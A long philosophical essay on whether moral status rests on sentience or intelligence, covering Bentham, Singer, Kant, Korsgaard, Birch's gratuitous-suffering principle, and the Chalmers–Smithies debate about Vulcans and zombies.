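# Sentience, intelligence and moral weight

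## What do sentience, intelligence and moral weight mean?

Most people think that humans and dogs matter morally for their own sake and that coffee mugs do not. Moral philosophers disagree about what makes the difference, and about whether all the beings that matter do so to the same degree. The dispute is mostly about two properties, the capacity to feel and the capacity to reason. Ordinary adult humans have both, so it is easy to mistake which one makes them matter. Infants, animals and a few imagined creatures are useful test cases because they can have one capacity with little or none of the other. Some of the disagreement arises because writers use the same words for different things.

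Consciousness is subjective experience. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) gives the example of a child who chases a ball across a field. Physics can describe how both move, but only the child smells the grass and feels excitement. Birch concedes that "what it's like" is hardly a definition, since it only points to examples. He keeps it because richer definitions bring in contested theories, such as the view that experience is something over and above the physical brain. Much of what a brain does is unconscious. For example, a person who lifts a cup does not feel the tiny corrections of grip that keep it from slipping.

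Valence is the quality that makes an experience feel good or bad. Alarm and excitement both rouse a person, but alarm feels bad and excitement feels good. Birch imagines a drug that turns the badness of pain into pleasure but leaves the patient just as roused. Such a drug would transform medicine, while one that made the patient drowsy but left the pain feeling just as bad would be of little use. The nature of valence is an open question. It may be a raw quality of experience, a way of representing something as good or bad for oneself, or a kind of inner command to get more or less of the experience. On the representational account, valence can exist without being felt, which is one reason to define sentience as requiring both consciousness and valence.

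### Two senses of "sentience"

"Sentience" has a broad sense and a narrow one, which Chalmers names separately in *Sentience and Moral Status*. He calls the broad sense, consciousness itself, "consciousness sentience", and the narrow sense, the capacity for experiences with valence such as pleasure and suffering, "affective sentience". Chalmers also notes a looser use, in which sentience is responsiveness to stimuli, with or without consciousness. A motion detector would come close to being sentient in this sense.

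Chalmers finds the ambiguity in the work of Richard Ryder, the animal rights activist who introduced the word "sentientism". Ryder treated "conscious" and "sentient" as equivalent, but in the same passage described pain and pleasure as the two poles of consciousness. Writers still use "sentient" in both senses. *Neurobiological emergentism*, a paper on the biology of subjective experience, favors the broad sense, arguing that sentience means feeling and that all subjective experience is felt. Browning and Birch (2022) observe in *Animal sentience* that debates about animal welfare law usually concern the narrow sense.

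From here on, sentience means the capacity for experiences with valence, such as pain, pleasure, fear or joy. A dog that yelps in pain when someone steps on its paw is sentient. Every sentient being is therefore conscious, but a being could be conscious without being sentient. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that the earliest nerve nets produced an experience without content, like static on a television screen. If the experience felt neither good nor bad, the animal was conscious but not sentient. Philosophers also imagine more sophisticated examples, such as Chalmers's "philosophical Vulcans", who think and act consciously but have no good or bad feelings.

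The two senses of "sentience" lead to two moral theories with similar names. Affective sentientism is the view that a being has moral status if and only if it is capable of experiences with valence. Consciousness sentientism requires only a capacity for conscious experience. A writer who says that "all and only sentient beings matter" could hold either view.

### Feeling without much reasoning, and the reverse

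Intelligence is a set of abilities that includes reasoning, learning, planning and solving problems. A person uses it to work out a new route home when a bridge is closed. Its definition doesn't include feeling, just as the definition of sentience doesn't include reasoning. Birch stresses that a being can have experiences without being able to reflect on them, or even to judge that it is having them.

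Newborn babies are the clearest human case. They cannot plan or explain where it hurts, so for a long time people could doubt that they felt pain. Goksan, Hartley and colleagues (2015), in *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain*, scanned the brains of newborns and adults during a brief noxious stimulus. In the newborns, they found significant activity in 18 of the 20 brain regions active in the adults. The exceptions were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, which are both involved in emotion.

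Brain scans record activity, not experience, so felt pain has to be inferred from them. Ranger and Grunau (2015), in *How do babies feel pain?*, raise the worry that crying and a faster heartbeat might be reflexes. They read the scans as suggesting that healthy full-term newborns experience some aspects of pain much as adults do. *Synchronous brain activity in newborn infants and their mothers*, a later study protocol, cites the same findings as suggesting that infants can experience the affective side of pain in the same way as adults. That reading is too strong, given the two regions that showed no activity. The more cautious reading is enough here, because it attributes pain to newborns without attributing any ability to reason.

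*Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species*, a report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, compares a dog at the vet with a human patient facing a painful procedure. The human knows what the procedure is for and that the pain will end, while the dog knows neither. The dog's weaker understanding does not dull the pain and may well make the experience worse.

The converse, intelligence without sentience, is conceivable but has no agreed example. In 1958 the philosopher Herbert Feigl noted that electronic machines were already carrying out proofs, forecasts and games, and suggested that sentience might need complex organic processes. Birch doubts that sentience must be organic, but he also separates it from intelligence. He told Strickland in *Worry About Sentient AI* that many animals might have feeling without reflection, and that AI might have a good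 deal of reflection without any feeling. The extreme case is the philosophers' "zombie", an imagined being as much like a human as possible but with no experience.

Being able to conceive of feeling without thought or a persisting self proves only that the concepts differ. Birch allows that feeling might in fact require some minimum of thought or a persisting self. That would be a discovery about minds, and nobody can assume it in advance.

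### Who can suffer a wrong and who can commit one

Welfare is how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it. A toothache lowers a horse's welfare whether or not its owner notices. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of. Hedonists count only pleasure and pain, desire theorists count the satisfaction of desires, and objective-list theorists count goods such as knowledge and friendship, often alongside pleasure. A being that wants things but feels nothing would have no welfare according to hedonists, but might have some according to desire theorists.

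A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal whose suffering we have some reason to avoid for the animal's sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. A fingernail has no moral status, and its owner needs no justification for cutting it. Breaking a mug may wrong its owner but, as Rethink Priorities notes, cannot wrong the mug. Rethink Priorities calls this property "moral standing" and uses "moral status" to mean the degree to which a being's interests count.

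Moral weight is how much a being's interests count when they compete with those of others. Suppose a dog and a woman are in pain and there is only one dose of painkiller. If she should get it because her interests count for more, she has the greater moral weight. Her interests might count for more because she is suffering more than the dog, or because equal suffering matters more in a human. Philosophers disagree about whether equal suffering ever does matter more in a human. On the unitarian view, equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them, while on the hierarchical view they count for more in beings of higher moral status.

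A being with moral status is a moral patient, which means that others can wrong it. A moral agent can itself do wrong, because it can understand reasons for and against an action and act on them. Newborns and dogs are patients but not agents. A cat that plays with a wounded mouse does nothing wrong, because it doesn't know there is anything to consider, but an adult human who tortured the mouse for fun would be doing wrong.

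Intelligence is relevant to moral agency, because it makes no sense to blame a creature that cannot understand what it is doing. This does not mean that only agents can be moral patients, or that a better reasoner has a stronger claim not to suffer. Some philosophers do connect agency to moral status. Immanuel Kant grounded the dignity of persons in their autonomy, the capacity to set ends through practical reasoning, and David DeGrazia includes moral agency in a list of features that may raise a being's status. Such a connection needs its own argument, because being responsible for one's actions does not settle what one is owed by others.

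Agency can also be confused with moral agency. Rethink Priorities lists agency alongside sentience as a possible basis for mattering morally, and by agency it means the capacity for desires, plans and preferences. A dog that wants to go out has some of this capacity but is not a moral agent.

### A formula for keeping the claims apart

When it is uncertain whether a being can feel, a simple product helps to keep the questions separate:

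**expected weight of a harm = p × w × m**

Here p is the probability that the being is sentient, w is the welfare it loses from the harm if it is sentient, and m is its status multiplier, a number that reflects its level of moral status. The last two factors follow what Rethink Priorities calls status-adjusted welfare, in which m runs from 0 to 1. Unitarians set m at 1 for every being with moral status, so it doesn't change their result.

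Suppose a hook injures a trout. If, to use invented figures, the probability that the trout is sentient is 0.5, the loss of welfare is 10 units and the multiplier is 0.4, then the weighted loss is 0.5 × 10 × 0.4 = 2. For a human, whose sentience is not in doubt and whose multiplier is 1, the same loss of welfare comes to 10.

Someone who says that a fish's injury counts for a fifth as much as a human's could have different reasons for saying so. They might think that fish probably feel nothing, that fish feel pain only faintly, or that fish pain matters less however intense it is. Better experiments could overturn the first view, but no experiment on fish would, by itself, settle whether their pain matters less than an equal human pain.

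The product is only an accounting method and does not prove any ethical claim. It treats harm as a quantity that can be discounted for uncertainty, but many moral theories do not treat harm this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes non-utilitarian approaches in which a being's moral status gives others reasons that can conflict with producing the best total consequences. For instance, a right not to be killed does not gradually weaken as the total changes. Comparing w across species is also difficult, and adding up small harms to many beings requires a further assumption that some philosophers reject.

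The formula usefully shows that intelligence could enter through p, as evidence of sentience. Birch thinks that intelligent animals have more ways of displaying their sentience to human observers, which makes it easier to detect without necessarily making them more sentient. But evidence of sentience need not involve reasoning at all. In experiments that Browning and Birch review, Lynne Sneddon and colleagues injected rainbow trout with acetic acid. The fish rubbed their lips on the walls and floor of the tank and ate less, and morphine greatly reduced such effects. Critics reply that trout lack a neocortex, the part of the brain most closely associated with conscious experience in humans. Nobody has shown that a neocortex is necessary for pain, but behaviour alone does not settle the matter either, since a single-celled paramecium also backs away from acid. A value of p strictly between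 0 and 1 fairly represents that dispute. Birch uses the term "sentience candidate" for this kind of case, meaning a being whose sentience is a realistic possibility and for which there is enough evidence to design precautions.

Intelligence could also affect w by changing how much a being loses. Peter Singer argues that greater mental powers, such as anticipation and detailed memory, help explain why a human dying of cancer is likely to suffer more than a mouse. In the case of the dog at the vet, less intelligence may mean more suffering. Since greater intelligence does not by itself mean greater suffering, anyone making a claim about w should specify the capacity and the situation involved.

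Shelly Kagan, who defends the hierarchical view, makes the claim about m. He holds that a given unit of welfare has more value in an individual of higher status, and that more developed psychological capacities help to confer that status. Singer accepts that mental powers can affect w but denies that they affect m. His position is consistent, so the two claims are separate.

Intelligence might by itself give moral status to a being that is not sentient at all. The formula leaves out this possibility, because the product is 0 whenever p is 0. Chalmers takes it seriously even for zombies, because intelligence, rationality and agency might confer some moral status without consciousness. He leans towards the view that zombies do not matter, yet if he had to choose between killing one conscious chicken and killing a planet of zombies, he would kill the chicken. He reasons that even a one-in-a-thousand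 chance that a zombie matters as much as a chicken would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken, since 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. Chalmers is supposing that zombies certainly feel nothing, so p is 0 for them, and the 0.001 is the probability that they matter anyway.

Someone can accept one of these four claims without accepting the others, and combining them carelessly can count the same fact more than once. Rethink Priorities warns of this for theories on which a greater capacity for welfare also raises moral status, since that capacity has already given the animal's life more weight before the multiplier for status is applied. If someone halves each of p, w and m because an animal is less intelligent, the harm keeps only an eighth of its original weight, and each halving needs its own justification.

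## Is the capacity to suffer enough to ground duties?

The usual argument that the capacity to suffer is enough to ground duties has two premises. The first is that a sentient being can be in states that are bad for it. The second is that if a state is bad for a being, others have some reason, for that being's sake, not to cause it. If both are true, anyone who can act on reasons has at least one duty to any being that can suffer. This duty is modest, because other reasons can outweigh the reason not to cause pain, as when a vet hurts a dog to save its leg. But someone who hurts a dog on a whim has no competing reason, so the act is wrong.

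The most famous statement of this idea is a footnote in Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Bentham was a utilitarian, who thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. He complained that jurists had neglected animals' interests and so let the law class them as things, much as it had classed slaves. He hoped people would one day see that neither the number of a creature's legs nor the colour of a person's skin is a reason to abandon them to a tormentor. He then asked whether reason or language could mark the boundary instead. He claimed that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old infant, but added that it would make no difference if this were false. Bentham thought that it was beside the point whether animals can reason or talk, and that what people should ask is "Can they suffer?"

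In the 1970s Peter Singer recast the argument in terms of interests. A stone has no interests because nothing we do to it could affect its welfare, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked because it will suffer. Singer holds that a being must have the capacity for suffering and enjoyment to have interests, and that this capacity is enough to give it at least an interest in not suffering. He also adds a principle of equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* quotes his comparison of the racist, who gives extra weight to the interests of his own race, with the "speciesist", who does the same for his own species. This principle goes further than the two premises, which require only that the mouse's interest count for something.

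The first premise is hard to deny. Birch's example of imaginary drugs illustrates that pain is bad for a patient because of how it feels, and a being can feel pain with no idea where or why it hurts. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Moral Status*, contrast this with a car's "need" for petrol. The car stops without it, but it has no point of view from which stopping is bad.

### From "bad for it" to "a reason for me"

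The second premise is more controversial. A toothache is bad for the person who has it and gives that person a reason to see a dentist, but it is less obvious why it gives a stranger a reason to act. Losing a chess match is also bad for the loser, yet that hardly gives their opponent a reason to lose on purpose.

Thomas Nagel (1979) argues in *The Limits of Objectivity* that pain gives rise to agent-neutral reasons, which are reasons for anyone, whoever they are. If a man is groaning in the next hospital bed, Nagel thinks it would be crazy to ask why anyone else should want him to have a painkiller. He thinks the answer is obvious, because pain is awful and the man's pain is "just as awful as yours". Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contrast these reasons with the agent-relative reasons that come from personal projects. If a woman badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, other people can see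 why she should train for it without having any reason to help her climb it.

Nagel (1986), in *The View from Nowhere*, explains why he treats the badness of pain as agent-neutral. He argues that a person in pain recognises it as bad without any thought of himself, so the judgment still holds when he considers the pain from outside and concludes that it "ought not to go on, whoever is having it". Nagel's example is a man in hospital, but the explanation fits infants and animals at least as well, because it does not require the sufferer to have a concept of self.

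Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that the conclusion does not follow. Two pains can be equally awful without either being bad from everyone's point of view. An egoist could accept everything Nagel says about the two hospital beds and infer only that each patient has an equally strong reason to want his own pain to stop. Nagel would also have to show that the awfulness is itself agent-neutral, and Carlson thinks he has not done so. In *The Reasons We Can Share*, the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard rejects the choice between neutral and relative values and argues that values are intersubjective, meaning that they depend on the relations between persons.

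Carlson is right about the logic, but his objection applies to human pain as much as to animal pain. Someone who uses it to dismiss a dog's suffering also loses Nagel's reason for caring about other people's pain. The argument for duties to animals also needs less than Nagel claims. It requires only that a person has some reason not to inflict pain, not that everyone has a reason to relieve every pain. Hardly anyone denies that we have some reason not to hurt humans, so those who deny it for animals have to explain the difference. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Can They Suffer?* (2022) presents a choice between giving equal consideration to all who can suffer and finding a difference between all humans and all other animals that justifies hurting only the animals. On the hierarchical view, which lies between these options, animal suffering counts, but for less.

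### Infants, disability and the test of reason

Bentham's remark about the horse and the infant has grown into a standard argument against treating reason, the obvious candidate, as the difference. Newborns cannot reason, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities reason less well than some animals do. Yet nearly everyone believes that it is possible to wrong a newborn or a disabled person. If they are right, moral status does not require reason. Philosophers call this the argument from species overlap or, less aptly, the argument from "marginal cases". *Commentary on Koplin and Wilkinson* (2019) extends it to language and self-awareness, on the grounds that whichever trait one picks, some animal will have more of it than some human.

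If we keep the judgement about infants, the argument shows that the ability to reason is not required. It does not prove that suffering is enough, because infants might matter for a different reason that leaves animals out. One suggestion is their potential, since a newborn will normally learn to reason and a puppy will not. DeGrazia and Millum reply that a potential person does not already have the status of a person, just as an apple seed does not already have leaves. Potential also fails to cover someone whose disability is permanent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Kantian philosopher Allen Wood gives direct consideration to beings that could have a rational nature, once had one, have part of one or have the conditions necessary for one. That covers many more humans, but it seems to include many animals too, since a dog has the perception, memory and desire on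 which reasoning depends.

Another suggestion is that duties depend on species membership. On this view, we have duties to every human, including those who will never reason, because every human belongs to a kind whose members characteristically do. DeGrazia and Millum answer that every human also belongs to the kinds primate, mammal and vertebrate, so singling out the species is arbitrary. This goes slightly too far, since species explains why never speaking is a misfortune for a child but not for a dog. But that misfortune bears on what help the child should get with speaking, and doesn't explain why the child's pain should give others a reason to act and the dog's should not.

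Special relations might explain why humans owe more to one another, as parents owe more to their own children, but these duties add to the ones everyone has. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a parent has two reasons not to kill his child, the child's moral status and his relationship to the child. A stranger has only the first reason and still may not kill the child. If duties depended only on affection or kinship, an orphan whom nobody loved would have no claim on anyone. If the relation is simply that of being fellow humans, the explanation again relies on species membership.

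Some disability theorists object to comparing people with severe cognitive disabilities to animals. Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has such disabilities, complains that those who make the comparison often know very little about the people they describe, and overlook their affection, their humour and their pleasure in things like music. The comparison has also been used to excuse confining and neglecting disabled people, so it can do harm even when its purpose is to raise the standing of animals. Kittay also rejects its underlying assumption that a list of psychological capacities settles what a person is owed. She gives moral importance to being some mother's child, a relation she thinks others have to respect too.

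Supporters of the argument can accept the correction about what disabled people are like, since it gives them no reason to think less of animals. Giving up the comparison with disabled people would be harder, because writers turned to permanent disability to answer the reply from potential, which infants alone leave open. But the case for duties to animals does not need this comparison. In an example from DeGrazia and Millum, someone repeatedly beats a wild bird until it dies. The bird belongs to nobody and had not attacked anyone, and nobody else will ever find out. The act is plainly wrong, although it damages no property and upsets no animal lover. DeGrazia and Millum conclude that the only adequate explanation is that it wrongs the bird.

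### Duties about animals and duties to them

Immanuel Kant divided the world into persons, who are rational and exist as ends in themselves, and things, including animals, which have value only as means. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that a man who shoots his dog when it is too old to work fails in no duty to the dog, "for the dog cannot judge". Kant thinks the man still does wrong, because he damages his own humanity, and people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. Philosophers call the man's duty indirect because it concerns the dog but he owes it to himself.

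Birch defends Kant against a well-known criticism from Robert Nozick, who suggested that Kant's view would permit cruelty to animals by anyone who separated animals from humans in his mind so firmly that he never became cruel to people. Kant can answer that such a man still neglects his duty to cultivate sympathy, whether or not anyone else gets hurt. Birch thinks other objections are stronger. Some people have no empathy to erode, which seems to leave them free to torture animals. A chief executive who emails his farmers an order to pack their chickens more tightly may be no less kind to people afterwards, however much the chickens suffer. And if a dog's pain didn't matter in itself, it would be puzzling that ignoring it should coarsen a person more than breaking up an old chair does.

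Peter Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion through contractualism, the view that moral rules are those rational agents would agree to live by. Animals cannot take part in such an agreement, so it does not protect them directly. Infants and severely disabled people cannot take part either, but the people making the agreement care about their own families. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers argued in 2011 that people could reasonably refuse any agreement that left their children unprotected. The encyclopedia adds that philosophers dispute whether this gives anyone a reason to spare a child for the child's own sake. In *The Animals Issue* (1992), Carruthers accepted that cruelty to animals shows bad character and offends animal lovers, whose concerns deserve a hearing. Birch replies that his chief executive could hear those concerns respectfully and still send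 the same email. Carruthers also called concern with animal welfare "an irrelevance to be opposed rather than encouraged", though Birch doubts that he still thinks so.

Contractualism explains why only rational agents make the rules, but the rules can also protect others, since adults can agree on a rule for the sake of infants. Carruthers could reply that self-interested contractors would agree to such a rule only because they are attached to infants. Infants would then have the same derivative standing as pets, differing only in how strongly adults are attached to them. Many people will find that harder to believe than the claim that an animal's pain matters.

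Korsgaard argues from Kantian premises that humans have direct duties to animals. She accepts that only humans can have duties, because only they can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a good reason to act. But what they owe to others depends on what they demand for themselves, and much of this has nothing to do with reason. When a person asks others not to hurt her, she asks them to treat her natural concern to avoid pain as something of value. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Korsgaard says that many such concerns "spring from our animal nature, not from our rational nature". A dog shares this concern, so if the person's pain matters because it is bad for her, the dog's pain matters for the same reason. According to Birch, Korsgaard's later view is that animals are ends in themselves, and that they value things in the morally relevant sense through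 experiences that feel good or bad.

A more orthodox Kantian could reply that a person's pain matters because a rational being has asked others to treat it as mattering. A dog cannot make that request, so its pain would give nobody a reason to relieve it. This keeps Kant's view that we owe duties only to rational beings, but it seems to misidentify why pain matters. A woman in agony wants relief because of the agony, and her ability to endorse that wish on reflection is not what makes the agony bad. Korsgaard's version also has a clear advantage over Kant's because it explains duties to infants without appealing to what they will become.

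### Agreement on gratuitous suffering

Birch also cites Martha Nussbaum, who, like Korsgaard, combines a non-utilitarian theory with duties to all sentient beings. For Nussbaum, justice means helping creatures to flourish in the way their form of life allows. She thinks someone can thwart a plant but cannot wrong it, because the plant does not feel the setback as bad. Despite their many disagreements, utilitarians, Korsgaard and Nussbaum all give fundamental importance to experiences with valence. Orthodox Kantians do not, so Birch looks for a weaker principle that they could accept too.

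He proposes, as Framework Principle 1, that people ought at minimum to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether intentionally or through recklessness or negligence. He uses "suffering" for any experience that feels bad, including mild ones. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible on every reasonable ethical view, like torturing an animal for fun. It is also gratuitous if the activity is defensible on at least one such view but the people engaged in it fail to take proportionate steps to prevent the suffering. For example, even if raising pigs for meat is defensible, pigs suffer gratuitously when a driver leaves them in a hot lorry because he can't be bothered to park in the shade.

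Earlier writers had proposed reducing animal suffering as far as "reasonably possible". Birch thinks this asks for more than people agree on, since it is always reasonably possible to stop farming, or even to stop driving to spare the animals that cars hit. A proportionate step does enough, given the reasons for the activity and the likely severity and duration of the suffering. People will disagree about what is enough, and Birch leaves that to informed and inclusive democratic procedures. He has separate rules for beings whose sentience is uncertain.

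People can support the principle for very different reasons. Utilitarians can appeal to total happiness, Kantians to a duty to oneself, and Jains and Buddhists to ahimsa, or non-violence. Birch describes a debate in the Talmud over a verse in Exodus that tells a man to help his enemy's donkey when it collapses under its load. The rabbis agreed that there is a duty to prevent animal suffering but disagreed about whether it came from scripture or from rabbinic decree. In the wider consensus, too, people agree on the principle but disagree about its basis. Their agreement therefore supports the claim that causing gratuitous suffering is wrong, but it does not show that the wrong is done to the animal, because a Kantian can accept the principle and still believe that we have no duties to animals themselves.

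John Adenitire (2026), in *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator*, objects to Birch's method. A standard that has to satisfy deeply opposed moral and religious outlooks will tend to be the lowest one they share, and he thinks Birch risks lowering it further by including academic positions that deny animals any moral status. Adenitire prefers an approach based on rights, which he considers more robust but less likely to be adopted. Birch concedes that his principle is very thin, but says that a more demanding one would lose the consensus he needs. He still uses it to argue that bans on octopus farming and on boiling animals alive without stunning them first would be proportionate. But someone who weighs the costs differently could accept the principle and still reject both bans, so Adenitire's worry is fair. How much protection animals get depends almost entirely on the judgement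 of proportionality, and the people making it may care very little about animals.

The claim that animal suffering matters for its own sake therefore still needs an argument, and DeGrazia has tried to give one. In a commentary on Birch's book, he supports its practical project but notes that Birch endorses sentientism while trying to stay neutral among reasonable views. In *Investigating Moral Status*, DeGrazia (2026) argues for sentientism directly. He sets out seven criteria for judging theories of moral status and examines humanism, theories based on personhood, and alternatives based on life, agency and sentience. He concludes that any viable theory will have sentience at its core, and sketches three ethical theories that build on sentience in different ways.

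The core might be the argument he gave with Millum. A sentient being has interests, at least an interest in not suffering, and they see no compelling reason to deny the moral importance of any being's interests. The burden of proof is therefore on anyone who would exclude some of those interests. Kant and Carruthers both tried to meet it, but neither convincingly explained what is wrong with beating the bird. Sentientists disagree about why sentience gives a being moral status. *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* (2025) rejects the explanation that sentience matters because it gives a being the capacity for welfare, and argues that it matters because it gives the being a level of welfare. On either explanation, a being that can suffer has moral status.

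### Some duty and equal duties

The two premises establish that a sentient being's suffering counts, but not how much, so they are compatible with both the hierarchical and unitarian views. Equality requires a further principle, such as Singer's.

Even equal consideration does not lead to equal duties. DeGrazia and Millum give equal weight to comparable interests, but a child has an interest in education and a cat does not, so we owe schooling only to the child. They also think that only some sentient beings have rights, which they understand as protections against being sacrificed for the greater good. In their view, persons have rights because they understand their lives as continuing stories. A being with some awareness of itself over time has rights that are easier to override, and, as a first approximation, a sentient being with no self-awareness has none. It would then be permissible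 to cause such an animal moderate pain if this were necessary to prevent greater harm to another, even though its pain counts as much as the same pain in anyone else.

In the footnote where he asks whether animals can suffer, Bentham saw good reason to let people eat animals but none to let people torment them. He thought animals were never the worse for being eaten, because they do not dread the future as humans do and death at human hands is usually quicker than death in the wild.

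## Can a being matter if it thinks but feels neither good nor bad?

If a being can suffer, others have at least one duty to it. That leaves open whether others could have duties to a being that can neither suffer nor enjoy anything. Affective sentientists think not, because they hold that sentience is both necessary and sufficient for moral status. Chalmers agrees that sentience is sufficient but finds the claim that it is necessary almost obviously false.

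### Five Vulcans or one human

His case rests on philosophical Vulcans, who think but have no good or bad feelings. The name comes from *Star Trek*, though the Vulcans in the series do have emotions, which they have learned to control. A philosophical Vulcan would not eat good food for enjoyment or lose its temper, but it could still try to advance science or help those around it because it judges these goals important.

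As far as Chalmers knows, no human being is like this. One of the nearest cases he mentions is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness. But she has plenty of pleasant experiences, so she is at most half a Vulcan. People with anhedonia, a syndrome associated with major depression, have a greatly reduced ability to feel pleasure.

In Chalmers's version of the trolley problem, someone must choose whether a runaway trolley kills one ordinary human or five Vulcans. He would save the Vulcans. He also thinks it would be monstrous for a driver to kill a Vulcan to save an hour. He does not envy Vulcans and would refuse an operation to become one, and he allows that the joy or misery in a human's future might decide a choice between one Vulcan and one human. But he judges that killing a Vulcan is roughly as bad as killing a human and far worse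 than killing a chicken.

It is hard to be sure that we are imagining a Vulcan correctly. Anyone who pictures a Vulcan scientist at work may also picture some curiosity, or some satisfaction when the experiment succeeds. Smithies, who defends affective sentientism in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, warns that taking away bodily pleasure and pain is not enough to turn someone into a Vulcan. He borrows an example from Fred Feldman, in which an injured motorcyclist has had so strong an anaesthetic that he has no sensations, yet is pleased to have survived. A Vulcan could not be pleased even in this way, and it could not long for anything or dread its own death.

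Some philosophers think every conscious state feels at least slightly good or bad, so they deny that Vulcans are possible. Chalmers replies that many ordinary perceptions and thoughts seem to feel neither good nor bad, and that standard scientific models of affect include a neutral point. Smithies also accepts that Vulcans are conceivable, but he and Chalmers disagree about whether Vulcans matter.

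### People with a very narrow range of feeling

Chalmers supports his intuition with an argument about humans whose best experiences are barely pleasant and whose worst are barely unpleasant. Someone who thinks that Vulcans do not matter has to say how much these people matter. If they matter as much as anyone else, a tiny difference in feeling separates a being with full moral status from a being with none. If they matter only a fraction as much, a placid woman presumably matters less than her excitable sister. Chalmers calls this second answer monstrous, and few people would defend it.

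The first answer is easier to defend. A small difference in capacity can make a large difference in status if status requires the capacity but doesn't increase with it. Chalmers seems to need such a threshold too. On the view he finds most attractive, full moral status begins with conscious thought, so a creature that had one dim thought would have the same status as a human, while a creature that fell just short would not. If he can say that having some thought differs in kind from having none, his opponents can say the same about feeling.

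They still have to explain why the last trace of feeling should matter so much. Hedonists will find this difficult, because on their theory a person with very faint feelings has little to lose by dying, even if her interests count in full. A non-hedonist can say that feeling makes other goods possible. Once a woman cares at all about her friends and her research, her friendships and discoveries can be good for her. Smithies has a theory of this sort, on which something is good for a person only if it connects with what she is disposed to feel drawn to.

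Smithies's theory works well for someone who has faint feelings about everything. But suppose a woman thinks and plans exactly as a Vulcan does, and the only thing she ever feels drawn to is the taste of mint. On his theory, if someone killed her when she was close to curing malaria, the only good she would lose is the taste of mint. People who find that incredible share most of the intuition behind the Vulcan cases, and they don't need to assume anything about small differences at the boundary.

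### What rules out the zombies

Smithies tries to explain away the intuition that killing a Vulcan is wrong. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great work of art for one's own convenience, yet neither has any welfare. They can matter because of what they mean to beings that do have welfare, and the same might be true of Vulcans. Chalmers answers that we can stipulate that a Vulcan's death makes no difference to anyone else. He still finds the killing about as bad as killing a human, whereas most people would not think destroying a painting is that bad.

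Zombies are a harder problem. Smithies is confident that these unconscious beings have no moral status, and Chalmers leans the same way, but Smithies asks what could explain this. In an earlier work, Chalmers described consciousness as the ground of all value. If being conscious is good for every conscious being, then every such being has something to lose and therefore matters. But this does not explain why zombies don't matter, since a zombie might have other goods, such as friends or achievements.

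Smithies also doubts that consciousness is always good for the one who has it. The philosopher G. E. Moore compared two worlds with nobody in them, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and judged the beautiful one better, even though its beauty is good for no one. Consciousness might likewise be valuable without being good for the one who has it.

Smithies's own explanation of why zombies do not matter can be set out in steps:

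1. A being has moral status only if things can be good or bad for it.
2. Things can be good or bad for a being only if it has intrinsic desires, which means that it wants some things for their own sake.
3. An intrinsic desire always gives the one who has it some reason to act.
4. Being motivated to do something gives no such reason unless one is also disposed to feel drawn to it.
5. Zombies and Vulcans are not disposed to feel drawn to anything.

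If all five claims are true, zombies have no moral status, and neither do Vulcans.

The link between desire and what is good for a being comes from the resonance constraint, which Peter Railton proposed in 1986. Railton thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception" of someone's good if that good could completely fail to engage him. To support the constraint, Smithies imagines a blob on the ocean floor. In the simplest version, which Chalmers discusses, the blob has only occasional experiences of brightness. In a fuller version it can also think "That is red", but it doesn't care about red things or its own survival. Smithies argues that nobody could benefit this creature by moving red objects closer, or harm it by taking them away. Someone could destroy it, but only in the sense that one can destroy a machine.

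Chalmers is less sure about the simple blob than about Vulcans. He is inclined to give it partial moral status, because any experience might put a creature in touch with something and so give it a kind of meaning, but he admits he could be wrong. He doubts the resonance constraint, and adds that a sufficiently rational blob would probably find its experience attractive even if the constraint is true. This last reply is weak, because a blob that could assess its own experiences would be a very different creature, and the two philosophers disagree about whether it could find them attractive without any feelings. Chalmers is much more confident that a blob matters once it can consciously think.

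In *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, Willem van der Deijl, a consciousness sentientist, takes a different approach to the blob. He imagines Constanze, whose illness traps her in a conscious state that is neither good nor bad for her overall. If a cure existed, we would have a moral reason to give it to her for her own sake, even if she had been ill since birth. Her moral status therefore cannot depend on her experience being valuable to her, or on an immediate capacity for good experiences, which she lacks. Basing it on a more remote capacity, of the kind that treatment could bring out, would extend moral status too far, since a frozen embryo also has such a capacity.

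The remaining explanation is van der Deijl's own, that Constanze has a level of welfare, which happens to be zero. A stone has no level, just as someone without a bank account has no balance. The distinction is a good one, but Smithies can accept it and say that the blob, like the stone, has no level of welfare. Constanze's case does not settle the matter, because a cure would restore her to a life she could care about.

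### Radioman and the reasons of a Vulcan

Whether the resonance constraint excludes Vulcans depends on whether they have desires. On one common theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this theory, a Vulcan who works to advance science has desires, and so does a zombie who behaves the same way. Anyone who says Vulcans satisfy the constraint for this reason must say the same of zombies.

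Smithies therefore rejects the theory, using an example from Warren Quinn. Radioman is disposed to turn on any radio that he finds turned off. He does not want to hear music or news, and he feels no pleasure when a radio is on and no annoyance when it is off. Smithies thinks that Radioman has no reason to turn on radios, whereas someone who wants gin rather than vodka has at least some reason to order gin. If intrinsic desires always give reasons, Radioman has no desire to turn on radios, so motivation is not enough for desire. According to Smithies, Radioman lacks any feeling of attraction. A person who simply feels like doing a handstand has a reason to do one, because the feeling presents the handstand as attractive.

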